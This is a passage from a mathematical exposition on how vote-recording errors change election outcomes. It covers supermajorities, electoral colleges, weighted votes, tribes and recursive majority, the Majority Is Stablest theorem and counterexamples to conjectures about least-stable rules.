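Moving the threshold away from half lowers the noise sensitivity, and moving it an equal distance up or down has the same effect. But the values in the last two columns rise as the raw noise sensitivity falls. As with unanimity among three voters, the rule appears robust because it nearly always gives the same answer. Pourbabaee and Echenique use thresholds that are a fixed multiple of √n away from a tie, and a later section explains what a planner gives up by using them.

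A two-thirds requirement is a more extreme case. Under uniform voting, the number of yes votes has a standard deviation of √n/2, so two thirds of the electorate is √n/3 standard deviations above the average. That is one standard deviation for nine voters, 3.3 for 101 and 10.5 for 1,001. The probability that a proposal passes is about 0.03% with 101 voters and around 10⁻²⁶ with 1,001. Noise sensitivity can never exceed twice this probability, 2α, so it is practically zero in any large electorate, whatever the error rate.

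Errors can still easily defeat the few proposals that should pass. With 1,001 voters, a proposal needs 668 votes, and those that pass usually do so with only a vote or two to spare. At δ = 1%, errors remove 6.7 yes votes on average and add 3.3, enough to defeat roughly seven in ten of the proposals that should have passed. With 10,001 voters, errors would defeat nearly all of them. So a near-zero figure for a supermajority rule mostly reflects the assumption that voters decide by coin toss. Real two-thirds votes often concern proposals with broad support, which require the later calculation for an electorate with a known margin.

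### Two-tier voting

Many countries choose a government through districts, each of which decides by majority and then casts one or more votes in a second count. The noise sensitivity of such a system follows from the noise sensitivities of the district votes and the second count.

Suppose that the districts do not overlap and that each uses a balanced rule. Under uniform voting, the districts' true results are then independent fair coin tosses. Errors reverse each result with probability NS(district rule), independently of the other districts. Because the district rule is balanced, a yes is as likely to turn into a no as the reverse. So the upper tier faces exactly the situation in which the voters started, with uniform votes and independent flips, but with a higher flip probability:

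NS(whole system at δ) = NS(upper rule at δ′), where δ′ = NS(district rule at δ).

This composition rule is exact for any number of voters. For example, with nine voters in three districts of three and δ = 10%, each district's result flips with probability 13.6%. Applying majority of three again at that flip probability gives the two-stage vote a noise sensitivity of 17.9%, compared with 17.6% for a direct majority vote among the nine.

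The gap widens in larger systems. With many large equal districts at δ = 1%, errors change 6.4% of the district results, and applying Sheppard's formula again with 6.4% as the flip probability gives 16.3% for the whole system. A third tier would raise this to 26%. For small δ, two tiers give about 0.51 × δ^(1/4), so halving the risk of a wrong result would require cutting the error rate to a sixteenth. Mossel derives the same fourth-root growth for an electoral college in which the number of districts equals the number of voters in each.

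That growth rate requires many districts as well as many voters. Heilman compares a national majority vote with a system of 51 equal states, a simplified US electoral college, and finds that random errors are about 5.7 times as likely to change the result in the 51-state system. By the composition rule, when errors are very rare, the upper tier multiplies the flip probability by the sum of its influences, which is about √(2 × 51/π) ≈ 5.7. The ratio is smaller when errors are more frequent.

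| δ | National majority | 51 equal large states | Ratio | Very many districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 3.1% | 4.9 | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 3.8 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 6.4% | 15.7% | 2.5 | 16.3% |
| 10% | 20.5% | 29.7% | 1.4 | 29.9% |

Heilman states the approximation for error rates below one in 51, but at δ = 1% the ratio is already less than half of 5.7. The college is clearly worse at every error rate in the table, but how much worse depends on the rate, so giving a single multiplier without the error rate is misleading.

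The size of a large district hardly affects the chance that errors reverse its result, so making districts unequal leaves δ′ the same and changes only the weights in the upper tier. For very rare errors, districts with weights w₁, w₂, ... behave like (Σw)²/Σw² equal ones. The 538 electoral votes allotted after the 2010 census behave like about 28 equal states, which makes the electoral college's risk 4.2 times that of a national majority vote. This agrees well with Heilman's simulation using state sizes from that census, which found a ratio of more than four. He argues that the real system's departures from the model (Maine and Nebraska split their votes, and the House of Representatives resolves a tie) are too rare or too small to alter this.

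Safe districts matter more, because a district with a lopsided electorate almost never changes its result through random error and so enters the calculation only as a fixed number of votes for one side. If 40 of 51 equal states are safe and split evenly, a majority of the other eleven decides the outcome, and the noise sensitivity at δ = 1% is 13.1% instead of 15.7%. If the safe states split 22 to 18, the side with 22 needs only four of the eleven, so the upper tier is no longer balanced. The comparison with a national vote also changes, since the safe states' large majorities count in full there.

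The composition rule fails for districts that lean one way without being safe. If a district's result is yes with probability p, errors turn a true yes into a no with probability NS/(2p) and a true no into a yes with probability NS/(2(1 − p)). These probabilities are equal only when p is one half. In a large district whose threshold is low enough that p is 90%, errors at δ = 1% reverse 1.6% of true yes results and 14% of true no results. The upper-tier calculation then has to use both probabilities, which is easy in a simulation but leaves no short formula.

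Past elections give a rough check on the direction of the effect. Heilman lists US presidential elections in which changing a small number of votes in the right states would have elected a different president. In 2000, 269 changed votes in Florida would have been enough, although the loser led by about half a million votes nationally. In 1976, when the winner led by 1.7 million votes nationally, 12,791 changed votes in Ohio and Mississippi would have been enough. The exception is 1880. The national margin was about 2,000 votes (historians disagree on the figure), so around 1,000 changes would have reversed the popular vote, while reversing the electoral college took 8,416 changes across five states. These counts assume that somebody picks the votes to change. They support the claim that the electoral college is more often close to a reversal than the popular vote, but they can't confirm a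 ratio of four, which concerns random errors.

### Weighted votes

In a shareholders' meeting or a council of states of different sizes, the rule is the sign of w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ − c, for some weights w and a threshold c. The true and recorded weighted sums have correlation ρ for any weights. If no voter holds a large part of the total weight, both sums are again nearly normal and the formulas above still apply. The approximation fails if a few voters dominate, but the rule's noise sensitivity still has an upper limit.

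Benjamini and colleagues showed that the noise sensitivity of a weighted vote is at most a constant times δ^(1/4), and asked what the best exponent was. Peres proved that it is 1/2. For all weights, all thresholds and any number of voters,

NS(δ) ≤ 2√δ for δ up to 1/2.

For large electorates and small δ, the constant 2 improves to √(2/π) (about 0.80), compared with 2/π (about 0.64) for simple majority. So, at least in this limit, no system of weights can be more than about 26% worse than giving everyone an equal vote.

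The proof can be illustrated with δ = 1%, a threshold of zero and no ties. Each voter is assigned at random to one of 100 groups. Reversing all the votes in one group has the same effect as the noise, since each voter is in that group with probability 1%. If the reversal changes the result, the group's weighted total must have had the same sign as the original result. If the group's total is too small to change the result, the two signs agree half the time. The chance of a change is therefore twice the amount by which the overall chance of agreement exceeds one half.

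But the signs of the 100 groups are like 100 fair coin tosses. The result can agree with at most the groups on the larger side, which number 53.98 on average. So the chance of agreement is at most 53.98%, and the noise sensitivity is at most 7.96%. This is much tighter than the 20% from the simple formula 2√δ, and not far above majority's 6.4%. Peres handles a nonzero threshold by treating it as the weight of an extra voter whose vote is never misrecorded. Possible ties add at most about 0.8 percentage points to the bound for 10,001 voters.

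Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that simple majority is the most sensitive of all weighted votes, for every odd number of voters and every level of noise. Biswas and Sarkar show that this is true for one and three voters but false for every odd number from five up. Their counterexample gives three voters a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 2.

The five-voter counterexample has little practical importance because majority is more sensitive than the weighted rule at realistic error rates. Comparing the two rules' polynomials shows that the weighted rule is more sensitive only when δ exceeds 27.6%, and at δ = 40% the difference is about 0.12 percentage points. The counterexamples don't refute a weaker form of the conjecture, in which no weighted vote exceeds (2/π)√δ by more than a negligible amount for small δ. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) lists this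 weaker form as unsolved, with Peres's constant as the best known.

### Thresholds of polynomials

Some rules depend on combinations of votes. For example, a funding body might give a project one point for each supporter and a bonus for each pair of supporters from different departments, and approve it if the score is high enough. Such a rule compares a polynomial in the votes to a threshold. The polynomial here has degree two because each bonus depends on the product of two votes, while weighted voting uses a polynomial of degree one.

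*Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Harsha, Klivans and Meka, 2009) gave the first nontrivial bound for higher degrees d, a constant times δ^(1/(4d + 6)). For degree two that is a fourteenth root, which shrinks very slowly as errors become rarer. Daniel Kane later proved a bound within logarithmic factors of √δ. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the influences in any such rule add up to at most 8d√n. This settled a well-known form of a conjecture by Gotsman and Linial. Brynmor Chapman had refuted the original, more exact version in 2018.

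Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026), in *Estimates for the Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, combine this with Peres's argument to obtain

NS(δ) ≤ 8d√δ.

With the same grouping as before, now into 1/δ groups, the rule becomes a threshold of a polynomial in the groups' signs. The polynomial still has degree at most d, and the rule's influences add up to at most 8d√(1/δ). The noise reverses one group chosen at random, so the chance of a change is that sum divided by the number of groups.

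The bound shows that for rules of this type, of any fixed degree, noise sensitivity grows at worst in proportion to √δ, as it does for majority rule. But it is a weak numerical estimate. At degree two and δ = 1% it gives 160%, and it improves on the trivial limit of 50% only when δ is below about 0.1%. Simulation would be a better way to assess an actual rule of this type.

Chang and colleagues also give a bound that holds for every two-option rule and depends on the rule's Boolean surface area. This is the average, over all profiles, of the square root of the number of voters who could reverse the result by changing their own vote. The noise sensitivity is at most √(δ/2) times the surface area. For majority rule with many voters, the surface area is about 1.13, so the bound is 0.80√δ, compared with a true value of about 0.64√δ. For other rules, one can estimate the surface area by sampling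 profiles, which takes n + 1 applications of the rule per profile. A single estimate gives an approximate bound for all flip probabilities up to 1/2.

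## Testing whether a rule stays predictable as voters are added

As voters are added, the noise sensitivity of a direct majority vote approaches a limit (6.4% at δ = 1%). Under some other rules, it keeps rising until the recorded result gives no information about the true one. Benjamini and colleagues found a test that distinguishes the two kinds of rule using only the voters' influences.

### Sensitive and stable sequences

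The test applies to a sequence of rules for larger and larger electorates, such as majority rule for 3, 5, 7, ... voters. The sequence is noise-sensitive if, for every fixed flip probability δ strictly between 0 and 1/2, NS(δ) approaches the baseline 2p(1 − p) as voters are added, so that the true and recorded decisions become independent in the limit. The sequence is noise-stable if, for any positive level, a small enough δ keeps NS(δ) below that level for every electorate in the sequence.

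Rules can be classified this way only by letting the number of voters, n, grow while δ stays fixed. For a single rule, NS(δ) is at most δn, the expected number of errors, so it approaches zero as errors become rare. Unless the rule is constant, NS(δ) is also below the baseline at every δ below 1/2, because every term of the rule's polynomial keeps some correlation with its noisy version.

Garban and Steif note that a sequence can be both sensitive and stable only if its variance tends to zero. The two-thirds requirement under uniform voting is an example of a sequence that is both, since its baseline tends to zero. The rest of this section therefore assumes that p stays away from 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

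A sequence can also be neither noise-stable nor noise-sensitive. Suppose a proposal needs the chair's vote and also the approval of the other members, who use a balanced, noise-sensitive rule. With many members, NS(δ) approaches (1 + δ)/4. This limit is at least 25% however rare the errors are, but it is below the 37.5% baseline because the chair's recorded vote still carries some information.

### The squared-influence test

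A sequence of voting rules is noise-sensitive if W, the sum of the voters' squared influences, tends to zero as voters are added. For monotone rules the converse also holds, so if W stays above some positive number, the sequence is not noise-sensitive.

The polynomial form of the rule explains the converse. Separating the constant term from the rest of the stability formula gives

NS(δ) = 2p(1 − p) − ½ Σ (1 − 2δ)^|S| f̂(S)²,

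where the sum runs over all nonempty sets S of voters. Products of many votes add almost nothing to this sum. So NS(δ) approaches the baseline exactly when the weight on products of at most k votes vanishes for every fixed k. (This condition does not mention δ, so checking one flip probability is enough.) For a monotone rule, whose influences are the coefficients of the single votes, W is the total weight on single votes. Hence, for a monotone rule of any size,

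NS(δ) ≤ 2p(1 − p) − ½(1 − 2δ)W.

The bound is loose. For a large majority vote at δ = 1%, it gives 19%, while the true value is 6.4%. But if W stays above a fixed positive number as voters are added, the bound still keeps NS(δ) away from the baseline.

The other direction is harder, because the weight might disappear from single votes and yet remain on pairs or triples. Michel Talagrand ruled this out for pairs under monotone rules, and Benjamini and colleagues extended the argument to products of any k votes. For small W, the weight on such products is at most

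Cₖ × W × (log(1/W))^(k−1),

where Cₖ depends only on k. As W tends to zero, the logarithm grows too slowly to prevent the whole expression from vanishing.

A rule that is not monotone is first converted into a monotone one, one voter at a time. For each voter, the conversion uses every pair of profiles that differ only in that voter's vote. If the decision is yes when the voter votes no, and no when the voter votes yes, the two decisions are swapped. Swapping never raises any voter's influence, and it never makes the true decision harder to predict from the record. So if W vanishes for the original rule, it also vanishes for the monotone one. The monotone rule is then noise-sensitive, and so is the original, since its decision is at least as hard to predict.

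The original theorem gives a rate only when W falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n. Keller and Kindler (2010), in *Quantitative Relation Between Noise Sensitivity and Influences*, proved a version that does not involve n. *Enhanced noise sensitivity, 2D directed polymers and Stochastic Heat Flow* (2025) restates their result as a bound on the covariance between the true and recorded decisions by a power of W, with an exponent that depends on the noise level.

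The test also works under some other assumptions. Benjamini and colleagues show that the true decision still becomes unpredictable from the record if errors are one-sided, as when only yes votes go missing. Voters may also favour yes with a fixed probability other than one half, an extension that *Noise sensitivity in last-passage percolation* (2026) credits to Keller and Kindler and, independently, to Ahlberg, Broman, Griffiths and Morris. This extension is less useful for real elections than it may seem, because under majority rule even a 51% lean makes the result of a very large independent vote almost certain, so p tends to 1 and the distinction between sensitive and stable becomes meaningless.

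### Comparing the rule with weighted votes

Benjamini and colleagues also characterise noise sensitivity without using influences. A sequence of monotone rules is noise-sensitive if and only if its largest correlation with any weighted majority vote tends to zero. If all voters have the same influence, checking the correlation with simple majority is enough.

Half of this follows from the polynomial. Weighted majorities are stable, so nearly all the weight in their polynomials is on products of few votes, while a noise-sensitive rule has its weight on products of many. Their correlation vanishes because they have almost no terms in common. For the other half, suppose a monotone sequence is not noise-sensitive. If each voter's weight equals his or her influence, the result of the weighted vote stays correlated with the rule, by another theorem of Talagrand's, on the correlation between monotone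 rules.

The general test needs more than simple majorities within chosen groups of voters. For example, if the j-th voter has weight 1/√j, the weighted vote is stable, but its correlation with the simple majority of any group tends to zero as voters are added.

### Four rules put to the test

| Rule | Voters | Influence of each voter | Sum of squares W | Large electorates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
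| Majority | n | about √(2/(πn)) | tends to 2/π ≈ 0.64 | stable |
| Recursive majority of three | 3^h | (1/2)^h | (3/4)^h | sensitive |
| Tribes | n | about (ln n)/n | about (ln n)²/n | sensitive |
| Parity | n | 1 | n | sensitive |

**Majority.** The sum stays near 0.64, so the test rules out sensitivity. This alone does not prove stability, as the committee with a chair shows. Stability follows from Peres's bound of 2√δ, which holds for any number of voters and shrinks to zero as δ does.

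Zadik (2014), in *Noise sensitivity*, describes **recursive majority of three** as an election in rounds. The rule divides an ordered list of 3^h voters into consecutive triples, and each triple decides by majority. The results are then grouped into triples that vote the same way, and after h rounds one result remains. A voter is decisive only if the other two members disagree in every triple between that voter and the final result, which has probability (1/2)^h.

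By the composition rule, each level replaces a flip probability δ with 1.5δ − 1.5δ² + δ³. While δ is small, each level multiplies it by about 1.5. The results below start from a flip probability of 1%.

| Levels | Voters | W | NS, recursive majority | NS, direct majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.24 | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.056 | 26.5% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 14.3 million | 0.013 | 43.4% | 6.4% |
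| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.003 | 48.4% | 6.4% |

More accurate counting helps little, since six more levels are enough to cancel the benefit of a tenfold cut in the error rate. Adding levels also makes the rule agree less often with simple majority, as the second characterisation requires. With two levels, it agrees with a direct vote of the same nine people on 89% of profiles, but with ten levels it agrees with a direct vote on only about 60%.

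Each tier of majority voting multiplies W by a factor between 2/π and 3/4, so two tiers of large districts leave it at about 0.41 and three tiers at about 0.26. A federal system is therefore stable in the technical sense if its number of tiers is fixed, but delegated voting is not stable if the number of tiers keeps growing.

Michael Ben-Or and Nati Linial devised the **tribes** rule to give every voter little influence. It divides the electorate into equal groups, called tribes, and the decision is yes if at least one tribe votes yes unanimously. To keep yes and no about equally likely, the tribes must grow slowly as voters are added. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (2014) gives their size s as about log₂ n − log₂ log₂ n + 0.5, where n is the number of voters. With 709 tribes of ten, or 7,090 voters, the chance of a yes is almost exactly one half.

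A voter is decisive if the rest of the tribe votes yes and no other tribe is unanimous. *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions* (2024) gives the probability as

2^(−(s−1)) × (1 − 2^(−s))^(n/s − 1).

With 7,090 voters, each voter's influence under tribes is 0.098%, and W is 0.007. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that under any reasonably balanced rule, some voter has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. Tribes therefore keeps the largest influence as small as possible, up to a constant factor.

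Since W tends to zero, tribes is noise-sensitive, but the effect takes an enormous electorate to show. A unanimous tribe stays unanimous with probability (1 − δ)^s, and for a balanced rule with many tribes this leads to

NS(δ) ≈ 1 − 2^(−u), where u = 1 − (1 − δ)^s.

At δ = 1%, the chance that errors change the decision is 6.4% for the 7,090 voters, the same as for majority rule. It rises to 11.9% with 14.5 million voters and to about 16% with the world's population. Benjamini and colleagues observe that errors overwhelm this rule only when δ log n is large.

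Recursive majority, also noise-sensitive, already has an NS(δ) of 43% with 14 million voters. The 51-state college from the previous section, although technically stable, has an NS(δ) of 15.7%, which is worse than tribes with 14.5 million voters. For an actual electorate, one should calculate or simulate NS(δ), then use the test to check whether the figure will still apply if the electorate grows.

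**Parity** is the most noise-sensitive rule of all, even though every influence is 1, so W equals n and grows without limit. At δ = 1%, its noise sensitivity is already 43.5% with 101 voters and almost 50% with 1,001. The converse of the test fails here because parity is not monotone. Its influences are large, but all its weight is on the product of all n votes, and none is on single votes. The converse fails in much the same way for a rule that assigns yes or no to each profile by a coin toss.

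Whether parity is predictable also depends on how the errors arise. Exactly ten wrong votes always leave the recorded parity right, and exactly eleven always make it wrong, so someone who knows the number of errors can recover the true result. Benjamini and colleagues prove that rules for which W tends to zero remain unpredictable even if the number of errors is fixed in advance, provided it is a fixed share of the electorate strictly between none and all.

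### Equal treatment is not enough

Recursive majority and tribes are both monotone and transitive. A rule is transitive if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the electorate puts one in the other's place without changing the rule. So neither monotonicity nor this kind of equality among voters guarantees stability.

A stricter kind of symmetry among voters, where only the number of yes votes matters, does guarantee stability for monotone rules. Such a rule must be a threshold rule, which is stable by Peres's bound. The other two rules are fragile because they sort equal voters into groups and count agreement within each group. A planner who delegates decisions through layers of committees should therefore limit the number of layers, even if every member has the same power.

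### When votes change continuously

In a permanent online poll, voters can change their votes at any time, and the current totals determine the decision. *Volatility of Boolean functions* (Jonasson and Steif, 2015) studies how often the decision changes in such a setting. In its model, each voter reconsiders at random moments, on average once per unit of time (here, a year), and each time chooses by a fair coin toss. Two profiles t years apart then differ in the same way as a true and a recorded profile with flip probability δ = (1 − e^(−t))/2. Over one week, δ is about 0.95%, so under majority rule, decisions a week apart differ about 6.2% of the time.

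The decision can change many times between readings. The average number of changes in a year is half the sum of the influences, which is about 400 for a majority vote among a million people. Yet in about 24% of years, the majority decision doesn't change at all. A wide margin takes a long time to disappear, but once the vote is nearly tied, the decision repeatedly changes back and forth.

Jonasson and Steif call a sequence of rules volatile if, for any number K, the probability of more than K changes in a year tends to 1 as voters are added. They call it tame if, for any small probability ε, there is a K such that the probability of more than K changes in a year is below ε for every number of voters. A dictatorship is tame, averaging half a change a year. Majority rule is not volatile, because of the 24% of years without a change, and it is not tame either.

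Every tame sequence is noise-stable, and every noise-sensitive one is volatile as long as p stays away from 0 and 1. Neither converse holds. Majority rule is stable but not tame, and Galicza (2019), in *Pivotality versus noise stability for monotone transitive functions*, constructs a monotone, transitive rule that is both stable and volatile. It follows the majority unless exactly one side has unanimous tribes, in which case that side wins.

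Galicza makes the tribes slightly too large for unanimity to be likely, so at any given moment the decision is almost certainly the majority's, and the rule is stable. But as voters are added, more and more tribes on each side are one vote short of unanimity, so during the year changing votes keep making some of them unanimous and briefly overturning the decision. Forsström (2017), in *Denseness of volatile and nonvolatile sequences of functions*, shows that changing the decision on a vanishing share of profiles can make any sequence volatile. Such a change cannot make a stable sequence noise-sensitive.

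Jonasson and Steif conjectured that a transitive rule cannot be tame if p stays away from 0 and 1 and the average number of changes grows without limit. Forsström later found counterexamples in electorates where yes votes are extremely rare, and proposed a corrected conjecture. Long (2026) proved the corrected version in *Tameness of transitive Boolean functions*. The theorem covers any fixed probability of a yes vote, including one half, and in these cases Long also weakens transitivity to the condition that all voters have equal influence. So in a permanent vote where all voters have equal influence, the probability of more than K changes a year stays above some positive level, the same for every K, as the electorate grows.

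The proof uses the part of the rule's polynomial made up of products of at most d votes. Under a transitive rule in a large electorate, one changed vote barely moves this part. The proof multiplies each change in the decision by the simultaneous change in this part, then adds up the results over the year. If the decision changes only a few times, the total is close to zero. The average total is at least twice the weight on products of at most d votes, so that weight must tend to zero for every d. But tameness requires nearly all the weight to be on products of few votes. Both can be true only if the rule's variance tends to zero, which means one outcome becomes almost certain.

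Long also derives an explicit lower bound on the probability of many changes, but it is very weak. For majority rule, the bound is only about 0.1%, while the true probability is about 76%.

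## Choosing a voting rule that resists errors

A rule that ignores the votes and always returns the same decision has the lowest noise sensitivity. Each fairness requirement excludes some of the most robust rules, which raises the lowest noise sensitivity a planner can achieve.

### If both outcomes must be equally likely

Among balanced rules, the most robust is to let one voter decide. The proof, which Mossel calls folklore, uses the polynomial form of the rule. The constant term is the average of f, so it is zero for a balanced rule. Every other term multiplies at least one vote, which means that ρ^|S| is at most ρ. Since the squared coefficients add up to 1,

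stability = Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)² ≤ ρ Σ f̂(S)² = ρ.

With ρ = 1 − 2δ, this gives NS(δ) ≥ δ for every balanced rule and any number of voters.

To reach the bound, a rule must have all its weight on single votes, so f(x) = a₁x₁ + ... + aₙxₙ. Squaring this sum produces a term 2aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of voters. These terms must all vanish because the square of f is 1 on every profile, and they vanish only if at most one coefficient is nonzero. So f is xᵢ or −xᵢ for a single voter i. O'Donnell finds this "somewhat disappointing from the standpoint of election fairness".

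For a rule that returns yes with probability p, the same argument gives NS(δ) ≥ 4δp(1 − p), but only balanced and constant rules can reach this bound. At p = 25% and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.75%. A rule that returns yes only if two particular voters both vote yes has p = 25% and a noise sensitivity of 0.995%. Mossel lists the lowest achievable noise sensitivity for general p in large electorates as an open problem.

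### If no voter may have much influence

The natural next step is to limit every voter's influence. The Majority Is Stablest theorem shows that simple majority is then the best balanced rule, up to an error that vanishes as the limit on influence tightens. For every flip probability δ above zero and every ε > 0, there is a τ > 0 such that any balanced rule whose influences are all at most τ has

NS(δ) ≥ arccos(1 − 2δ)/π − ε.

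The first term on the right is the limit, for large electorates, of the probability that errors change the decision under majority rule, which is 6.4% at δ = 1%. The value of τ does not depend on the number of voters.

Khot and co-authors conjectured this in 2004 while studying how well a computer can split a network into two groups to cut as many links as possible. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved it in four steps in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (2008).

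1. Write the rule as a polynomial and shift a little of the noise into it, by multiplying each coefficient by (1 − γ)^|S| for a small γ. This almost removes the products of many votes and changes ρ only slightly.

2. Replace every vote by an independent normal variable. The stability formula contains only the coefficients, so it stays the same. For a plain sum of votes, the central limit theorem guarantees that the distribution hardly changes. The authors' invariance principle extends this to polynomials with products of up to d votes, with an error of order d × τ^(1/(8d)). Their proof swaps one vote at a time, and each swap matters little because that voter's influence is small.

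3. The new polynomial can take values outside the range between no and yes. Since its distribution is close to the old one, it rarely goes far outside, and trimming those values costs little.

4. Apply Borell's inequality, a 1985 result about normal variables. Among all functions of independent normal variables with values between 0 and 1 and a given average, the most stable returns 1 when one variable is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its stability equals the large-electorate limit for a threshold rule.

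Step 2 excludes the rule in which a single voter decides the outcome, because that rule's polynomial is just x₁, and a normal variable has a very different distribution from a vote that is always −1 or +1.

The theorem also covers unbalanced rules, because Borell's inequality holds for any average. If a low-influence rule returns yes with probability α, then NS(δ) is at least 2(α − Φρ(t, t)), up to a vanishing error. This bound is the limit of the noise sensitivity of a threshold rule with the same α. At α = 25% and δ = 1%, the bound is 5.1%, about five times the noise sensitivity of the rule that requires two particular voters' consent.

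*Majority is Stablest* (2012) gives a shorter proof, by induction on the number of voters, that needs neither Borell's inequality nor the invariance principle. The proof also yields Borell's inequality. Mossel's notes follow this approach.

The theorem also applies in a large electorate to every transitive rule, meaning one in which all voters have the same role, however large their influences are. The proof only needs the part of each voter's influence that comes from products of at most d votes to be small. Across all n voters, these parts add up to at most d, so under a transitive rule each is at most d/n. Therefore, in a very large electorate, no scheme of committees or tribes that treats all voters alike can resist errors noticeably better than majority.

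Mossel's notes weaken the condition on influence in another way, requiring only that no small group can noticeably shift the chance of a yes by fixing its votes before the others vote. Suppose a large electorate decides by majority, but one extra voter can reverse the result by voting no. That voter has influence 1, but fixing their vote in advance doesn't change the chance of a yes. At δ = 1%, this rule's noise sensitivity is 7.2%, above majority's 6.4%, as the theorem requires.

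A lottery avoids the restriction. If officials draw one voter at random, let that voter decide, and keep the same draw for any recount, every voter has the same chance of being drawn and the noise sensitivity is δ. But in a uniform electorate of a million, the drawn voter agrees with the majority only 50.04% of the time.

### A committee of seven

The theorem gives no useful bound for a small committee. Its error term is of order

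(1/(1 − ρ)) × log log(1/τ) / log(1/τ),

which shrinks extremely slowly. Take a million voters at δ = 1%, with τ equal to the influence of a voter under majority. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the error would be about 14, while noise sensitivity can't exceed 0.5.

For seven members, majority is not the best rule even if all members must have the same role. A better rule uses seven teams of three, chosen so that every two members share exactly one team. If the members are numbered 1 to 7, the teams can be 124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672 and 713. A proposal passes if at least one team is unanimously in favour. Any two teams have a member in common, so the two sides can't both have a unanimous team. Counting the vote profiles shows that one side always has such a team, so the rule treats the two options alike.

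| Rule for seven members | Influence of each member | NS at δ = 1% | Average number of members on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 31.3% | 2.12% | 4.59 |
| Unanimous team | 28.1% | 1.94% | 4.48 |
| One member decides | 100% or 0% | 1.00% | 4.00 |

Apart from renumbering the members, majority and the team rule are the only two monotone rules for seven members that give everyone the same role and treat the options alike. This can be shown by checking the possible winning groups of two and three members. The team rule is less sensitive than majority at every flip probability below about 10.3%, so it is the best rule of this kind in that range. Its drawback is that three members outvote four on 14 of the 128 profiles.

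The last column of the table shows why majority does badly here. Under a monotone rule, a member is on the winning side with probability one half plus half of that member's influence. Majority puts the most members on the winning side, so it has the largest sum of influences. When errors are rare, NS(δ) is close to δ times the sum of influences. A monotone rule that resists rare errors better than majority therefore puts fewer members on the winning side on average.

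Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026), in *When Majority Fails*, determine how rare the errors must be. For any odd n from five up, majority is the most sensitive of all balanced monotone rules when

δ < 4 / ((n + 7)(n − 1)).

For seven members this is 4.8%, so at δ = 1% every other balanced monotone rule is more robust than majority. This doesn't contradict Majority Is Stablest, which applies when δ stays fixed as the electorate grows, so the number of errors grows too. Seven members at δ = 1% make only 0.07 errors on average.

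### Whether equal weights are the worst weights

For every odd number of voters from five up, some weighted vote is more sensitive to errors than simple majority, contrary to a conjecture by Benjamini and colleagues. With five voters, one such rule uses weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The two heavy voters decide if they agree, and otherwise the majority of the other three decides. This rule differs from simple majority only when the three light voters unanimously oppose the two heavy ones, which happens in two of the 32 profiles.

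*A Counterexample to the "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture* (Jain, 2017) checks the counterexample by hand. When δ is close to one half, ρ is close to zero, and the stability of a balanced rule is approximately ρ times its weight on single votes. Under simple majority, each of the five voters has influence 3/8, so that weight is 5 × (3/8)² = 45/64. Under the weighted rule, a heavy voter is decisive in 8 of the 16 ways the others can vote and a light voter in 4, so their influences are 1/2 and 1/4. The weight on single votes is then 2 × (1/2)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 44/64, which makes the weighted rule slightly less stable. Jain credits Sivakanth Gopi with finding a counterexample first, in 2013.

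Gopi's counterexample for a general odd n reverses majority's decision on only two opposite profiles, each with a margin of one vote. For this rule Kamath and colleagues derive an exact formula, which in terms of noise sensitivity is

NS(weighted) − NS(majority) = [(1 − 2δ)m + δⁿ − (1 − δ)ⁿ] / 2ⁿ⁻².

m is the probability that two independent binomial counts, each with (n − 1)/2 trials and success probability δ, are equal. With five voters and δ = 1/3, each count is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, so m = 33/81. The bracket is 33/243 + 1/243 − 32/243 = 2/243, and dividing by 8 gives a gap of about 0.10 percentage points. Errors change the decision with probability 38.07% under the weighted rule and 37.96% under majority. At δ = 1%, majority has the higher probability, 1.84% against 1.72% for the weighted rule.

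For larger electorates, Kamath and colleagues find almost exactly the value of δ at which the conjecture starts to fail. It holds when δ is below the bound already given for monotone rules, and Gopi's rule is a counterexample for every δ between 4/((n − 3)² + 6) and one half.

| Voters | Conjecture holds for δ below | Conjecture fails for δ above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3% | 40% |
| 7 | 4.8% | 18.2% |
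| 21 | 0.71% | 1.21% |
| 101 | 0.0370% | 0.0416% |
| 1,001 | 0.000397% | 0.000402% |

The limits in the last column are not exact for small committees. With five voters, the conjecture already fails once δ reaches the 27.6% given earlier. Both limits approach 4/n², so in a large electorate the conjecture holds only when the expected number of errors is below about 4/n, which means that nearly every count is free of errors. At δ = 1%, the conjecture holds for up to 17 voters. It fails for 21 by the exact formula and for every larger odd number by the general bound.

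These failures have no practical importance in a large electorate. With 101 voters, Gopi's rule exceeds majority's noise sensitivity by less than 10⁻²⁹.

Kamath and colleagues therefore restate a version that Gopi had already proposed, with the large-electorate limit as the ceiling instead of the majority of the same size. For every balanced weighted vote with an odd number of voters, it would require

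NS(δ) ≤ arccos(1 − 2δ)/π.

This conjecture is still open. If it is true, then taking the limit as δ approaches one half shows that every balanced weighted vote has at least 2/π (about 0.637) of its weight on single votes. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* gave 1/2 as the best known lower bound in 2012, and *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound* (Fang and Wang, 2026) raised it to 0.551. With the new bound, the noise sensitivity of a balanced weighted vote at δ = 40% is at most 44.5%, compared with the conjectured maximum of 43.6%.

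The restated conjecture cannot extend to all balanced monotone rules, because tribes exceeds the ceiling in a large enough electorate.

### How majority can be both best and nearly worst

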